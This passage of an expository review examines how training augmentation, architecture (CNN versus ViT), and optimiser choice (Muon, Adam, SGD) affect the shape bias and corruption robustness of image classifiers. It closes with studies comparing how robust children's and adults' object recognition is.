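The higher shape bias of networks trained with SimCLR came from heavy data augmentation rather than from the training objective. SimCLR trains without labels by matching differently altered versions of the same picture. It gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for training with labels. A network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way as SimCLR's reached 40.4 percent.

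Architecture had a smaller effect than augmentation. AlexNet's shape bias was 8 points higher than ResNet-50's when both were trained with labels, and 15 points higher when both were trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood lowered shape bias only from 23.2 to 20.2 percent. This counts against Kayyam's claim that convolution causes texture bias, although this kind of attention is also a local operation. Burgert and colleagues more than doubled a ResNet-50's retained accuracy on finely shuffled pictures with a modern training recipe and no change to its architecture.

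### CNNs and ViTs with matched recipes

Early comparisons found ViTs much more robust than CNNs, but the ViTs were often larger and trained differently. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size, after training each for 100 passes through ImageNet. The two networks were almost equally accurate on undistorted photographs. The team then changed ResNet-50's training recipe one step at a time to bring it closer to DeiT-S's. The table shows mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better.

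| Network and recipe | Accuracy on ImageNet | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's whole recipe | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best mixture of the two | 75.7% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 |

The best mixture adopted a smoother learning-rate schedule and two of DeiT-S's augmentations, but kept ResNet-50's usual optimiser because DeiT-S's optimiser, AdamW, made ResNet-50 worse. It shrank the gap between the two models from 9.9 points to 4.3, so the training recipe accounts for more than half of it. Bai and colleagues still conclude that training differences are not the main cause of the gap, since DeiT-S remains ahead.

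An imitation experiment by Bai and colleagues gives better support for an effect of architecture. They trained ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs and DeiT-S to imitate ResNet-50's, using DeiT-S's training recipe both times. The ResNet-50 had an mCE of 54.2 and the DeiT-S 49.3, so each stayed closer to its own architecture's usual score than to its teacher's. Longer training didn't remove the difference. After 300 passes through the training data, DeiT-S had an mCE of 42.8, and ResNet-101, which is twice its size and about equally accurate on undistorted photographs, had 45.8.

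On another test the difference came entirely from training. An attacker placed four small patches with misleading textures on each picture. ResNet-50 got 19.7 percent right, and DeiT-S, a ViT, got 47.7 percent. Bai and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from CutMix, an augmentation used to train DeiT-S that pastes a piece of one training picture into another. When they trained ResNet-50 with CutMix and RandAugment, a random mixture of simple alterations, it reached 52.4 percent. Someone comparing only the two standard networks would probably have credited the advantage to the ViT's design.

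Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on ImageNet-C to the ViT's attention between patches. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested this by giving CNNs parts of a ViT's design other than attention. They trained every network with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe. A standard ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 51.2, compared with 42.8 for DeiT-S.

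- Cutting the picture into separate patches at the first layer, as ViTs do, lowered the mCE of one ResNet variant from 50.1 to 44.3 with 16-pixel patches. Patches of 4 pixels made it slightly worse.
- Larger filters, which cover more than the usual 3 by 3 positions, generally helped until the gain levelled off.
- Removing some of the activation layers, which apply a simple non-linear function to the signals, helped only in the right places. In one variant, keeping only the first of three lowered mCE from 49.0 to 46.6, and keeping only the second raised it to 63.3.

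A CNN that combined all three changes, without any attention, reached an mCE of 42.3. Its half-point lead over DeiT-S is too small to mean much, especially as Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen among designs by their scores on the same benchmarks. But attention is clearly not necessary to match a ViT's robustness. Architecture also matters when the training recipe is fixed, since mCE varied by nearly 9 points between CNNs of similar size.

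The labels "CNN" and "ViT" therefore describe inductive bias poorly. A CNN with large patches can be closer to a ViT than to an ordinary ResNet. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, similarly found no clear winner between recent CNNs and ViTs, and reported that both have texture and background biases. These comparisons all rely mainly on averages, though, which can hide differences between profiles.

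### The optimiser

The optimiser also belongs to the learner, and it is easier to isolate because researchers can change it and leave both architecture and data alone. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared three optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Adam also adjusts the size of the step for each weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. If the averaged gradient matrix is $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of its independent directions, Muon updates the weights $W$ by

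$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top,$$

which drops $\Sigma$ and takes an equally large step in every direction. The number $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Ruan and colleagues trained two small networks on ImageNet, the CNN ResNet-18 and the ViT ViT-S. They tuned each optimiser separately and then trained three networks per setting with different seeds. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over severities.

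| Network | Optimiser | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 19.8% | 24.1% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 23.2% | 27.2% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 24.5% | 27.1% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S | Adam | 54.5% | 42.4% | 61.2% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| ViT-S | SGD | 47.8% | 39.1% | 55.9% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | Muon | 55.9% | 44.0% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 55.8% |

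The standard deviation between seeds was 0.1 to 0.3 points for the overall averages. Most of the differences between optimisers are far larger, so the optimiser does affect robustness. An exception is Muon's lead over SGD on ResNet-18, which is 0.3 points overall and comes mostly from the noise distortions, while SGD is level or slightly ahead on blur and digital distortions. SGD beats Adam on the CNN but loses to it on the ViT, so the effect of each optimiser depends on the architecture.

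Changing the optimiser mostly raised or lowered the whole profile. For ViT-S, all three optimisers give the same order, with weather easiest, then digital distortions, noise and blur. For ResNet-18, noise is always hardest and blur next. The table can't show whether this difference in shape comes from the architecture, because the two networks also trained under different recipes, with ViT-S training for 300 passes through the data and ResNet-18 for 100. The table also doesn't adjust for accuracy on undistorted pictures, so part of Muon's lead may come from better recognition in general.

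Ruan and colleagues support their claim with a simplified mathematical model that shows inductive bias in its purest form. Its classes fall into groups, as dog breeds do. Each class has a feature of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a feature of strength $b$ that is its own. Let $\rho$ be how strongly the trained classifier separates groups, relative to how strongly it separates the $n$ classes within a group. Then

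$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2 n}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1 + \frac{an}{b}.$$

With equal strengths and 24 classes per group, $\rho$ is 5 for Muon and 25 for Adam. Both optimisers can reach the same training loss on the same data, but Adam's solution relies far more on the difference between groups. Muon's more balanced solution has a larger average margin, which is the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class. With a larger margin, a distortion can change the scores more before the model picks the wrong class. In the trained ViT-S, the margins at the last layer were 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD, and accuracy on distorted pictures followed the same order. But the mathematical model doesn't include blur or noise, so it can't predict which distortions an optimiser helps with.

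### Do people learn to be robust?

The same question applies to people. If human robustness came from long experience with poor viewing conditions, young children should have much less of it. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, giving 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults a version of the 16-category test. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the children pointed to an icon on a printed sheet without a time limit. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35 percent of the pixels, another saw the milder version of the eidolon distortion, and a third saw conflict images.

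Accuracy rose with age, most of all between the 4- to 6-year-olds and the 7- to 9-year-olds. But when images were distorted, the youngest children kept nearly the same share of their original accuracy as adults did. Much of their lower accuracy came from particular categories. For instance, they recognised 36 percent of undistorted clocks, compared with 97 percent for adults, but were close to adults on airplanes. When they answered with either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 88 percent of the time. Jang and colleagues suggest that people acquire robustness to noise partly through experience, citing evidence that children get better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of 3 and 5. This is compatible with the youngest children's nearly adult robustness if older children improve mainly at recognising objects in general.

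Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images a child has seen. They multiplied waking time by the number of times per second the eyes come to rest, 2.56 for the youngest group and 3.42 for adults. Because the view often barely changes, they also tried lower rates of one image per second, per eight seconds and per minute. Even by the highest estimate, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen only about 779 million images. The only network with similar accuracy, about 65 percent on the more distorted pictures, had processed 7.2 billion. Two networks trained on ImageNet had processed about as many images as a 4- to 6-year-old has seen by the higher estimates, but they were 15 to 30 percent less robust than those children.

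BiT-M, a CNN trained on 14 million images, matches 6- to 7-year-olds if one compares its dataset size with a count of one image per waking second for the children. That count is very rough, and the selection of pictures favours people, since at least two adults had recognised each original in an earlier experiment. Still, the number of images alone seems unlikely to explain human robustness.

This doesn't mean that people are born with the right inductive bias. Huber and colleagues point out that children's visual experience differs in kind from a collection of web photographs, because it is continuous, comes with touch and sound, and depends on where the child looks. Children may also learn from imagined or dreamed images. By age 4 they have had years of such experience, so the study can't separate its effects from those of evolution.

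In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved during training, imitating how a child's eyesight matures. These networks relied more on shape and withstood distortions better than networks with ordinary training. Because the training pictures included blurred and faint ones, some of the gain on similar distortions is to be expected by Mintun and colleagues' account. Training a control network on the same degraded pictures in random order would show whether their order also matters.
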